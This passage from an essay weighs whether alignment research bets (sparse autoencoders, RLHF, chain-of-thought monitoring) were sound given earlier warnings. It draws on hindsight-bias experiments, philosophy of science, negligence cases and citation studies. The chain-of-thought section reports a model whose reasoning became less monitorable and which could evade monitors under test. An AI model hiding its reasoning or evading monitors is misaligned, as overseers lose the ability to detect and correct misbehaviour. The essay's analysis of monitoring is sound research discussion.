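The reply is strongest against faulty memories. Fischhoff describes another study in which, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of various events. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The researchers could detect the errors only because they had kept the original answers.

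This is a good reason to trust the probabilities Casper published before Anthropic's May 2024 paper over anyone's later recollection of having warned about SAEs. The same caution applies to backers' recollections, including Christiano's account of what he expected from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although papers from the time support his account.

Backers answer that the outcome influences which documents a later critic finds. If SAEs had won, hardly anyone would now be looking for the 2023 post. A little experimental evidence supports this. In the two runs where Fischhoff asked, students who knew the outcome relied more on information from outside the text. Students who knew it also gave more reasons for their answers when guessing what others had thought. He suggested that knowing the outcome may help people know where to look. How much it proves to find any dissent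 at all, when nearly every method has some critics, is a separate question.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read a document once they have found it. In the passage about the Gurkhas, all the students read the same sentence saying that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. They rated the importance of this fact on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.78 among those told that the British won, 4.11 among those told that the Gurkhas won, and 4.28 among those told no outcome.

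The drawbridge experiment is even closer to the dispute because it included an earlier warning. Both the planners and the jurors received a memorandum in which the city's disaster commission said that ice or debris under the bridge could cause a flood, and recommended that the city consider employing an operator through the winter. After reading it, three-quarters of the planners decided against the operator, but most of the jurors held the city liable. The memorandum therefore didn't remove the effect of knowing about the flood. It may have reduced that effect, but we can't tell because Kamin and Rachlinski didn't run a version without the memorandum.

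Hindsight bias doesn't undermine the critics' claim about what was written and when, since a document can prove that somebody had reported a fault by a certain day. But the document doesn't show how much weight a sensible reader would have given the report at the time, and critics who know the outcome are poor judges of that.

The backers' claim is still a fair warning about selection and emphasis, but it applies to some dissent more than others. It is strong against the 2023 post, which few people seem to have noticed when it appeared. It is much weaker for over-optimisation in RLHF. The developers had published that evidence themselves before ChatGPT launched, so nobody had to find it later or guess whether they thought it mattered.

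An average bias of about ten points could make a reasonable gamble look like a blunder, but it is too small to justify dismissing a report that would have convinced most readers at the time.

### What reduces the bias

Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed attempts made by 1995 to reduce hindsight bias. Urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers, and warning them about the bias all failed. A critic's opening promise to avoid hindsight therefore gives readers little reassurance.

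Some methods reduced the bias a little, but none removed it completely. The most useful ones required people to explain why events might have turned out differently, or to list facts that supported other outcomes.

Kamin and Rachlinski tried a weaker version in some of their trials. The judge reminded jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone, but did not make them write anything down. Of the 25 jurors who received these instructions, 56.0 per cent held the city liable, compared with 57.7 per cent of the 26 who did not receive them. A modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups that small. Kamin and Rachlinski thought that jurors might have ignored the instructions, and suggested verdict forms that would make them write out the alternatives.

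A critic of the SAE bet could do the same by writing the best case for optimism a reader could have made in late 2023. That case would include the small models in the negative post, the coding explanation its author accepted, and the designs other researchers were proposing for more faithful autoencoders. Experiments on other kinds of judgement give some reason to expect this to help, though they don't show how well it would work in a technical dispute among people with reputations at stake.

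It would be better if the people judging a bet didn't know its outcome. Legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors assess a defendant's conduct before hearing about the harm, but they admitted that jurors would probably guess that there had been an accident. Similarly, most people who know enough to assess a 2023 paper on SAEs already know what happened next. For bets that are still open, critics and backers can avoid the problem by writing down now which objections they take seriously and what results they expect.

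## The view that a bet against known counterevidence can be sound

A backer can also give up the ignorance defence and admit that some of the objections were right, but argue that the bet was still a reasonable decision. Nanda does roughly this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and InstructGPT's developers have no other defence on over-optimisation.

The two sides then have to argue about whether the chance of success justified the effort, a question philosophers of science have written a good deal about.

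### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means making it more precise, applying it to new problems and drawing out testable consequences. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, explain that someone can pursue a theory without believing it or even thinking it probable. The evidence for accepting a theory often doesn't exist yet, and people do the research partly to get it. Analogies and rules of thumb are therefore respectable reasons to pursue a theory, although they are poor reasons to believe it.

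In late 2023, a researcher could have expected SAEs to fail at most practical tasks and still have had good reason to work on them. The November 2023 forum post was much stronger evidence against the claim that sparse features make better classifiers than against trying to build better SAEs.

This argument applies to research on a method but not to reliance on it. When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, customers got whatever the training had produced, including the faults. A company that deploys a model this way is acting as if the method works well enough for the purpose, and it needs evidence for that assumption.

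Laudan also proposed a rule that it is rational to work on a research tradition if it is improving at solving problems faster than any of its rivals. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) criticises this rule, with cognitive science as the main example. SAEs illustrate one difficulty with it. In 2024 researchers were making clear progress on reconstruction error but much less on practical tasks, so whether the rule favoured SAEs depends on which problems count, and SAE backers had mostly chosen the problems.

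### When a critique should stop a project

Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh a project's expected gains against the resources it requires. They take the idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that there are a great many hypotheses and that testing each one takes a lot of resources.

Suppose a project costs 1 and pays 20 if it works, and that p is the chance that it works. These numbers are invented, but they make the logic clear. The expected net gain is

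20p − 1

so the project is worth trying if p is above 5 per cent. If a critique lowers the chance from 10 to 4 per cent, the expected payoff falls from 2 to 0.8, which is less than the cost, and the team should stop. If a critique lowers the chance from 30 to 15 per cent, the expected payoff falls from 6 to 3, and the team should carry on.

The two critiques are about equally damaging. One lowers the odds of success from 1:9 to 1:24 and the other from 3:7 to 3:17, so each cuts the odds to roughly two-fifths of what they were. Two teams could agree about how good the same critique is and rightly make opposite decisions because they started with different chances of success. A critic who proves that an objection was strong must also show that it took the project below its threshold.

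The obvious worry is that backers supply the numbers. If they value success at 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent and hardly any critique could matter. People who hope to prevent a catastrophe may find such figures natural. The best check is to compare the project with its rivals. Duerr and Fischer distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is worth pursuing instead of something else. Suppose another method also costs 1 and has a 25 per cent chance of the same payoff. With a payoff of 20, its expected net gain is 4, compared with 2 for the project at 15 per cent. Raising both payoffs to 1,000 increases both expected gains, but the rival's is still larger. A team that can fund only one should switch, even though its own project is well above the threshold.

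A failed project can also teach useful lessons. Before finding the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not the particle turned up. In the invented example, if a failure taught lessons worth 0.5, the project would be worth trying at any chance above about 2.6 per cent, and the critique that lowered the chance to 4 per cent would no longer be a reason to stop. But backers can't assume that a failure will be informative. After DeepMind's negative results on SAEs, Smith and colleagues found it hard to draw a clear conclusion about what had gone wrong.

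### Lakatos on anomalies

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to keep a theory that conflicts with observations, and argued in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) that refutation alone is not a sufficient reason to eliminate one. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory of gravity, but they gave up the theory only when Einstein offered a better one.

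Astronomy has an even longer example. If the earth moves round the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838 because it was too small for earlier instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* uses this case to explain Lakatos's remark that all theories are "born refuted and die refuted".

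Part of his reasoning is that a test never involves one theory alone. He imagined radio astronomers whose measurements of a distant system of satellites contradict the best theory of gravity. They could blame that theory or the theory of radio waves they used to interpret the signals. Tests of SAEs leave a similar choice. The reader who examined the code behind the November 2023 post blamed the particular autoencoders, and Marks later argued that DeepMind's result had more to do with interpretability in general than with SAEs.

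Lakatos judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories in a programme share a hard core of central claims, which researchers protect by changing their other assumptions. For sparse autoencoders, the core might be that a model represents concepts as directions, with only a few active at once. The other assumptions would include the size of the dictionary, the form of the sparsity penalty and the choice of training data.

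Stubbornness has a limit in this account. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict surprising new facts and some of those predictions come true, as when Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. It is degenerating if new versions predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing. By that standard, a design that reduces feature absorption does little by itself to show that the SAE programme is progressive, because it only repairs a known fault. The expectation that interpretable features would help with practical tasks was a better test, and by early 2025 most of the careful comparisons had gone against it.

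Even then, Lakatos wouldn't have told anyone to stop, since he thought that degenerating programmes can sometimes recover. Peng and colleagues' claim that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts could be the start of a recovery or an attempt to save the method by changing its purpose. A backer can use Lakatos's account to answer someone who thinks one bad result should have ended the work, but it is less useful for deciding when to stop funding the work. Astronomers could also wait for an explanation of Mercury's orbit because Newton's theory predicted so much else correctly, whereas an alignment method may have to work before a particular system arrives.

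### Dividing a field's effort

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, doubted that Laudan's distinction was enough to justify work on an unlikely theory. Someone who wants true beliefs seems to have every reason to pursue the theory most likely to be true, because working on a false one tends to produce more falsehood. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher argued that pursuing the less likely theory makes sense only for someone in a community where others are pursuing its rival.

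He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. Everybody agrees that method 1 is more likely to succeed. If each chemist reasons alone, they all choose method 1, and if it is the wrong method, the whole community fails.

In one version of the model, the chance that method 1 succeeds with n workers is

p₁(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p₁ is the most that any amount of effort could achieve, and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. Method 2 has the same formula with a lower maximum, p₂, and gets the remaining N − n workers. For simplicity, Kitcher assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed. The community's total chance of success is then highest when

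n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 chemists, k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.2, the best division is 55 on the better method and 45 on the worse one. This gives the community a 70 per cent chance of success, compared with 50 per cent if everyone uses the better method. Moving 45 chemists off the better method barely lowers its chance of success.

Kitcher also showed that selfish motives can produce nearly the same result. Suppose everyone wants a prize for the discovery, and each person using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each person's chance of winning is then lower if they use a crowded method, which gives some people a reason to switch. In the example, they settle into a split of about 73 to 27 between the methods, and the community's chance of success is 69 per cent.

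The results are different if a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes much progress. One person who leaves the popular method achieves little, so the whole community can stay stuck on it. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors can help by moving a whole group at once. If one method could usefully occupy everybody, the community does best to put everybody on the better method. A small field with expensive methods may be in that position.

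Kitcher admitted that he idealised these chemists by assuming they know a lot about their chances of success and about what everyone else is doing. The University of Pennsylvania project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes work in which Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how such communities behave. They mainly criticise the claim that competition for prizes produces a good division of labour. Their criticism is a much weaker objection to the simpler point that a community can gain by not having everyone pursue the approach that looks most promising.

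Kitcher's argument best supports people who work on an unpopular method. SAEs were popular, so a critic could use the same argument to say that too few people were working on other methods.

In 2010, Kevin Zollman published a model of how a community can drop a good idea too soon. His example is the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, because the researcher had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most scientists then abandoned the idea for more than twenty years. Their decision was sensible because the study was large and careful, and the evidence for bacteria was thin.

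In Zollman's simulations, each scientist starts with random opinions about two methods. In every round she tries only the method she currently thinks better, a thousand times, then updates her opinions using her results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. One method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent, so a comparison of a thousand attempts with each would favour the wrong one nearly half the time.

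Zollman found that after 10,000 rounds, communities in which each scientist heard from only two others were more likely to have agreed on the better method than communities in which everyone heard everything. When information spread freely, a few misleading results could lead everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have shown it was better. Stubbornness could also keep a community from dropping the better method too soon. When scientists started with very strong opinions, the fully connected communities did best, but scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree.

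Zollman concluded that communities need diversity that lasts for a while and then ends. Wu and O’Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that whatever keeps scientists' practices diverse can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

The model supports the decision to keep working on SAEs after one negative result from two tiny models, but it doesn't justify a field that can't stop after many such results. It also applies to positive results, because an exciting early paper can draw everyone towards a method, just as a discouraging one can drive them away.

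### What the backers have to show

A community may benefit when some of its members make bets that are unlikely to succeed, but that doesn't show that a particular team made a sensible decision. To show that, there should be evidence from the time that the team acknowledged the counterevidence. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the team weighed the risk or thought of an excuse later. A published reply or a change of design would be enough. Ouyang and colleagues meet this condition for over-optimisation because they wrote that they had added a penalty to reduce it. Nanda's account of why SAEs were worth the effort is plausible, but he gave it in 2025, after his team had changed course.

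The size of the bet also has to match the odds, and a field can over-invest in a method even when each team's decision is reasonable. Suppose five teams each spend 1 on the same method, which works for all of them or none, and that success is still worth 20 in total. The field has spent 5, so the chance of success has to be above 25 per cent. If it is 15 per cent, each team can correctly say that the method is worth spending 1 on, but together they should expect to lose 2. Smith and colleagues' speculation that the field had over-invested in SAEs is a complaint of this kind, and it is compatible with thinking that the first few teams were right to try.

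A bet with a low chance of success is much easier to defend if an early test could end the project. Suppose the team whose chance had fallen to 4 per cent can first spend 0.1 on a trial that a working method always passes and a useless one passes a fifth of the time, and will spend the other 0.9 only after a pass. It would proceed to the full project 23 per cent of the time, so the expected cost would be about 0.31, well below the expected payoff of 0.8. The critique was a good reason not to commit the whole budget at the start, but the trial was still worth running. DeepMind's team deserves credit for running comparisons that SAEs could lose and then moving people to other work. But it did so only after expanding the bet, and a similar comparison would have been more useful earlier.

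Finally, the backers' public claims should have matched the odds they privately believed. A researcher who thinks a method has a 15 per cent chance of working may be right to pursue it. If she tells funders or policymakers that it will probably work, they may neglect other precautions and take a risk they never agreed to. Her bet may still have been sound, but she can't defend what she told them by saying she always knew it was a long shot. Outsiders seldom know the private odds. The dated probabilities Casper published about Anthropic's work are the right sort of record, although he was a critic, not a backer.

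### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI system reads this reasoning for signs of trouble. In 2023, before AI companies came to depend on such monitoring, Miles Turpin and colleagues published a serious reason to doubt it. They reported that models' written explanations could be unfaithful, meaning that they left out something that had influenced the answer.

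In July 2025 a large group of researchers led by Tomek Korbak recommended investing in the method anyway. They called it a "new and fragile opportunity" in the title of their paper, accepted that it would miss some misbehaviour, and advised using it alongside other safety methods. They also asked developers to consider how their decisions might make models harder to monitor. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that Jakub Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers co-authored a mid-2025 paper describing the method as valuable but fragile.

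By April 2026 OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and presented this as support for monitoring. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, had lower monitorability than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people were less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo quotes a stronger description of the change in monitorability from the model's safety documentation, "a substantial decrease".

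OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It added that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall. The company still called preserving monitorability a core research goal, but said the results showed the importance of auditing techniques that don't depend on the chain of thought.

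OpenAI therefore acknowledged the weakness before and while it expanded this bet, and its public claims were fairly modest. It described alignment as the main way to prevent misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer of protection. If the monitors miss something serious, the company won't be able to claim that nobody could have known.

The size of the bet is harder to judge. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misalignment to all external uses of Astra that involve tools, at what it called significant computing cost, while reporting that the model's reasoning had become less revealing. That can be sensible, because an imperfect monitor can still catch enough to justify its cost, and a more capable model may need closer monitoring. But outsiders can't check whether the expense is justified without knowing how much the monitors catch.

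The bet does worst at meeting the condition that a test could end it. OpenAI measures monitorability and published an unfavourable result, which is more than many backers do. But in the overview it did not name a level of monitorability below which it would stop relying on the monitors or withhold a model.

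## How visible the dissent had to be

OpenAI published the weaknesses of its chain-of-thought monitors itself, so it clearly knew about them. Most dissent comes from outside the team, though, and a backer of the bet may honestly say that the team never saw it. Product liability law and negligence law set different standards for how visible dissent must be. The choice of standard matters less to a backer who argues that the bet was reasonable despite its known faults, but a team can't have weighed an objection it never saw.

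### One article or a series of warnings

During an operation at Charing Cross Hospital, an anaesthetist kept a patient's arm in a position that damaged its nerves and paralysed it. Six months earlier, *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, had published an article warning that this position could cause this injury. The anaesthetist had missed the article. In *Crawford v Board of Governors of Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), the trial judge found negligence, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

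The Court of Appeal held that doctors can't read every article in the medical press and shouldn't be expected to adopt practices that are not yet widely established. The first point excuses a person who missed one article, even one in a famous journal. However, the court thought that disregarding a series of warnings could well be evidence of negligence.

Some arithmetic shows why a series is different. If a conscientious reader sees a share q of what her field publishes, her chance of missing all of n unrelated warnings is

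(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a researcher sees 30 per cent of relevant articles. She has a 70 per cent chance of missing any one article, but only a 17 per cent chance of missing all of five and a 3 per cent chance of missing all of ten. These figures assume that the warnings appear in different places. Someone who never visits a particular forum will miss five posts there as easily as one, so a critic can't judge how visible the dissent was just by counting warnings.

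By this standard, a researcher could reasonably have missed the November 2023 forum post about film reviews, because it was a single item. The published series on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) began only in 2024, and DeepMind's team changed course in March 2025, so it's hard to say the team ignored the series for long.

The series on sycophancy was complete much earlier. By October 2023 it included the measurements by Perez and colleagues, the survey by Casper and 31 co-authors, and the study of people's preferences by Sharma and colleagues. A developer who claimed in 2025 never to have seen any of this work would be admitting to a serious lapse, but OpenAI made no such claim about its GPT-4o update.

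### The hexamethonium death

On 4 May 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, inhaled hexamethonium. She felt ill the next day, her lungs failed, and she died on 2 June. The New York Times (2001) reported that a Johns Hopkins committee concluded the chemical had probably killed her. The committee also found published medical reports of the chemical's dangers that the investigator, Alkis Togias, had apparently missed.

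According to a teaching case from UM Health Research Ethics, Togias had searched for such reports in PubMed, the standard database of medical research, which did not then cover the 1950s. The case describes the relevant papers as easy to find through a web search, and criticises both Togias and the university's ethics committee for missing them.

Whether the old papers were visible enough is open to argument. In Togias's favour, he used the tool that most medical researchers would have used, and the chemical had a long history as an approved drug. Relias Media's *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* gives the university's explanation that this history was one reason neither he nor the ethics committee thought they needed to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration. An application would have given more people a chance to notice the danger. It also counts against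 him that he knew the exact name to search for and was about to give the chemical to healthy people, who would get no medical benefit from it.

I think the argument about coverage is stronger. A researcher can find out which years a database covers, so Togias could have known about this gap before he relied on the search. Missing a paper in a place one has searched is more excusable than not searching a place one knows to be relevant.

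Other evidence in this case had not been published, so Togias could not have found it by searching the literature. He had relied mainly on a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco, for evidence that people could safely inhale large doses. California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research* reports that the university announced, after Roche's death, that two volunteers in that study had become ill, one of them seriously, and that the researchers had not reported it.

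But he had seen another warning himself. The first volunteer in his own study developed symptoms, which he attributed to a cold or the acidity of the solution and did not report. He made the solution less acidic, and the second volunteer was fine; Roche was the third volunteer. The evidence a team can most easily see is often from its own work, and it may not appear in the published record at all.

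### How often people mention a rebuttal

Courts have to guess what a careful professional would have read. Citation researchers have measured something close to this by counting how often scientists who use a finding mention that someone has challenged it.

Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington chose seven prominent fisheries papers, all from *Nature* or *Science*, that other scientists had rebutted. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), later work had cited the seven papers 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times. In an average year, an original paper received 17 times more citations than a rebuttal.

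Banobi and colleagues also classified how later work treated the dispute. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011), only 5 per cent of the citations criticised the original papers, which were as popular after the rebuttals as before. Scientists who cited no rebuttal accepted the original uncritically. A few others cited a rebuttal as though it supported the paper it criticised.

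Rebuttals had more effect when they appeared in less prestigious journals, which is evidence against the idea that a famous journal makes dissent more visible. Those rebuttals were longer, averaging 7.2 pages compared with 1.7 in *Nature* and *Science*, and specialist journals may also better reach researchers in the field. By analogy, a warning about SAEs could be more effective in a forum that most SAE researchers read than in a general science journal.

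Seven papers from one field are a small sample, and someone who cites a paper for one finding has little reason to mention a rebuttal of another. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, examined 664 papers that cited a study containing a much-disputed projection that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. Only 11 per cent of them referred to the projection.

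Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, looked for cases where ignoring the dissent would be harder to excuse. They chose four psychological effects that large teams had failed to reproduce with samples 23 to 211 times the size of the original samples. They read 604 articles that cited the original studies shortly before the replication or in the years after it.

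The best-known original study, from 1998, was on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for a while. It had 67 participants and reported a very large effect, while the replication had 2,141 participants and found almost none. In 2017, the year after the replication, 20 per cent of the articles that cited the 1998 study also cited the replication. In 2019, 18 per cent did. The share of citations that were favourable fell only from 79 per cent before the replication to 77 per cent after it.

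Among people who cited a classic experiment on whether smiling makes things seem funnier, the share who also cited its failed replication rose over time from 13 to 41 per cent. The exception to the general neglect was a 2014 study of ego depletion. More than 88 per cent of the articles that cited it also cited the ego depletion replication, which had adapted its computer-based method. The 2014 study had only 36 citations, against 1,974 for the 1998 ego depletion study, and I suspect that most of them came from specialists who followed the dispute closely. If so, it was almost impossible for those specialists to miss the replication, though other researchers easily could.

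The neglect extends beyond psychology. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers that three big projects had tried to replicate, from psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded. They also checked 2,461 later articles that cited 34 of the failed papers, and about five-sixths of these articles were usable. Only 12 per cent acknowledged that the finding had failed to replicate. The share was 15 per cent for the papers from *Nature* and *Science*, 12 for psychology and 9 for economics.

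Even 12 per cent is high compared with the rate in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel 2022), which followed 98 psychology articles and found that fewer than 3 per cent of later articles cited the replication. All those replications came out together in one large project, so a reader could easily know about the project without knowing which of its many results concerned the article she was citing. A negative result in a long list is therefore less visible than the same result in its own paper.

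### What silence in the citations shows

According to these figures, most scientists who rely on a challenged finding don't mention the challenge. This helps a backer who says the team hadn't heard of a criticism. It also means that a critic who finds no reference to the dissent in a team's papers hasn't found anything unusual.

However, the figures don't show how many scientists knew about the failed replications. Twelve per cent of articles would mention a failed replication if 40 per cent of authors had heard of it and 30 per cent of those mentioned it, or if 15 per cent had heard of it and 80 per cent of those mentioned it. Hardwicke and colleagues say that authors who omitted the replication may not have known about it or may have chosen to leave it out. They also found that of 60 articles that cited both studies and still favoured the original, about half gave no argument for doing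 so, which suggests that some people evidently acknowledge a serious objection without answering it.

Others may quietly stop citing the finding. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations of 228 papers before and after somebody failed to replicate them. After allowing for the usual rise and fall in citations as a paper ages, they estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 14 per cent, from about 24 to 21 a year, and by more as time passed. Two earlier studies, including *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, which used 95 replications, had found no clear effect. Clark and colleagues studied many more failed replications, but they couldn't rule out other causes, such as a general loss of confidence in older methods.

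Dissent does reach people, but slowly and incompletely. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments in which belief in a finding fell sharply when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original and when the original researchers accepted that it invalidated their conclusion. The experiments were about the broader public, and specialists may pay less attention to where a result appears. Even so, the early record on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits both conditions quite well, because its developers reported over-optimisation in the same paper as their successes.

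None of this excuses ignorance. If most psychologists who cite the 1998 ego-depletion study overlook a replication more than thirty times its size, it may be better to conclude that most of them should read more carefully. As Simion pointed out about Goldberg's account, a community's bad habits are a poor guide to what its members owe other people.

### Where alignment researchers publish criticism

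The citation studies follow journal articles, but criticism of alignment methods is spread across conference papers, workshops, preprints, magazine essays, and forum posts and their comments. The November 2023 result and Casper's predictions appeared in forum posts, feature absorption in a research paper, and the most careful argument about what DeepMind's SAE results meant in a comment thread. A search limited to conference papers would find only the feature absorption paper, much as Togias's search found nothing from the 1950s.

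Votes are the crudest evidence of who noticed a post, because some people read without voting and votes can come long after it appears. A reference list, such as the one under OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement, is better evidence.

Kantamneni and colleagues left the November 2023 post out of their short list of negative results, although it reported one on the kind of task they were studying. They may have thought a trainee's experiment on two tiny models didn't deserve a citation. But if they didn't come across it while looking for such results, it would be harsh to blame a team that was building autoencoders in early 2024 for missing it too.

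The post was visible to some people, though, since Dan Hendrycks had mentored its author. Even so, the people about to make a decision may not know what others in their field know.

Forums partly make up for this because posting a failed experiment takes much less work than turning it into a paper that reviewers will accept. DeepMind's team, for example, announced its negative results in a post. Without forums, more such results would probably stay private. Many still do, because researchers have little incentive to write up an experiment that didn't work, and employees of AI companies may need permission to publish, as the former DeepMind staff member's account of monitored public statements suggests.

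Unpublished results strengthen the ignorance defence for outsiders, who could not have read them, just as Togias could not have read about the sick volunteers of 1978. The defence fails for the people who ran the experiments. If a laboratory privately found that a method fails at some task and then expanded its use for that task, it can't defend itself by pointing to the absence of published criticism.

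### From too little access to too much to read

In 1997, the European Court of Justice decided that relevant knowledge had to be accessible. The worry then was a journal that never left its region, such as the one in the Manchuria example. *The development risks defence*, written before mid-2019 by two advisers at the law firm Hogan Lovells, argued that this worry was out of date. Anyone could find a foreign journal in seconds and have a computer translate it, so producers could no longer realistically say that a paper was inaccessible.

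The advisers thought the new difficulty was the number of papers. They wrote that a search for measles and encephalitis would have produced a few hundred papers in 2000, but produced many tens of thousands by the time of their article. Reading 30,000 abstracts at one minute each would take a person 500 hours. Many results also come from sources without serious peer review, so readers can miss an accurate warning among unreliable ones. The advisers hoped artificial intelligence would help people find and summarise the relevant papers, but noted that this wouldn't settle which of several conflicting findings was valid.

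The argument is a good reason not to expect a team to have known everything online, but it is weaker for the two methods here. Very few people had published on SAEs by November 2023, and a team could have read nearly all their work in a few days. The literature on RLHF was far larger by then, but the survey by Casper and colleagues covered the main objections.

Finding dissent also depends on knowing what to look for. A critic in 2025 can search for SAEs losing to simpler classifiers, but a team in early 2024 could search only for the name of the method, though that was enough when there were few papers. Togias was better placed than that team because he knew both the name of the chemical and the organ it would enter.

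Volume is also a problem for the critic. The Hogan Lovells advisers doubted that anyone could reconstruct the online record of a given date a few years later, because websites change and disappear. A forum post may keep its date while its author edits the text, and its current score is weak evidence of how it looked in its first week. A critic who wants to show that a post was visible at the time should therefore look for an archived copy, an early comment or a link from another page.

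### A scale of visibility

Dissent can be anywhere from unavoidable to practically hidden. The levels below run from the most visible to the least.

1. The fault is in the method's own paper or in results the team produced itself. The ignorance defence fails. Anyone who adopted RLHF on the strength of the 2020 summarisation paper had the evidence of over-optimisation in the same document, and a backer who didn't read that far has a worse excuse than one who read it and went ahead.

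2. Somebody put the objection to the team directly, or published it beside the team's work. The defence fails for the people who received it. A critic may need private evidence to prove that they did, such as the recollection of the researcher who says he told everyone on WebGPT that honesty was a poor justification for it.

3. A survey or a series of warnings appeared where people in the field read. The defence fails for anyone who is making a large bet or expanding one. A student who is trying the method for the first time could still have missed the lot without being careless.

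4. A single paper or post appeared in a place the team uses. *Crawford* supports the backer here, and the defence normally holds for a first try. It gets weaker when the team expands the bet, if a search for the name of the method would have found the item. The November 2023 post belongs at this level.

5. The result belongs to a neighbouring field and concerns a different method. The 2018 experiment with scrambled image networks is an example for SAE researchers. A backer can fairly claim not to have known it, unless someone on the team came from that field. What the backer can't claim is that nobody could have thought of testing a method against a random version of itself.

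6. The item is obscure and in another field, or too old for the usual databases. The defence holds in almost every case. The exception is a decision that could seriously harm someone when the item was easy to find by other means, which is what the critics say about the hexamethonium papers.

An item's level can change, so a critic has to use its level on the day of the decision. The film-review post is easier to find now than it was in 2023, because DeepMind's results have given people a reason to search for it. Feature absorption was at the fourth level when Chanin and colleagues published their paper in September 2024, and it moved up as other researchers discussed it and tried to fix it.

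How far down the scale a team has to look depends on what it is about to do. The first level is probably enough for two researchers who want to spend a month on a new kind of autoencoder, since they will learn more from the experiment than from a long search. A laboratory about to move most of its interpretability staff to the method can spare one of them for a week to search the third and fourth levels. A company preparing to release a chatbot to the public should search further still.

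## How credible and specific the dissent had to be

A team that saw an objection can still say it had no good reason to believe it. Nobody can follow up every complaint about a method, so a critic of the team must also show that a careful reader would have taken this one seriously. Courts faced the same problem in two drug cases, one about an unproven warning and the other about a striking trial result that experts could explain in two ways.

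### A warning without proof

From 1959 to 1985, British doctors gave nearly 2,000 children with poor growth a hormone extracted from the pituitary glands of corpses. The Medical Research Council (MRC) ran the programme as a clinical trial until 1 July 1977, when the Department of Health took over. In October 1976 Alan Dickinson, a veterinary scientist who studied the sheep disease scrapie, telephoned the MRC to warn that the hormone might transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease in humans.

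The BMJ's *Growth hormone deaths blamed on MRC and DoH* (1996) reports that Dickinson sent a letter in February 1977 with four suggestions for making the hormone safer. Officials never acted on two of them, only partly followed a third, and did not adopt the fourth, excluding glands from people who had had dementia, until 1980. The MRC asked two virologists for advice, but only in December 1977. One of them, Peter Wildy, replied that any clinician using the hormone had to know of "the gruesome possibilities and their imponderable probabilities". The concerns reached the committee that oversaw manufacture but not the clinicians' committee.

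The programme ended in 1985, after the first patients died of CJD. In July 1996 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Morland, ruled that it had been negligent not to pass on the scientists' concerns, and that passing them on would probably have led to the suspension of treatment from 1 July 1977. The BMJ reported that he blamed both the Department and the MRC, although a health minister later told Parliament that the judge had blamed only the Department. According to the summary in Medical Law Reports' *N v United Kingdom Research Council; The CJD Litigation* (1996), the families also alleged that officials had failed to reappraise the programme properly in 1973 and 1974. The judge found negligence only from 1 July 1977, about nine months after Dickinson's telephone call.

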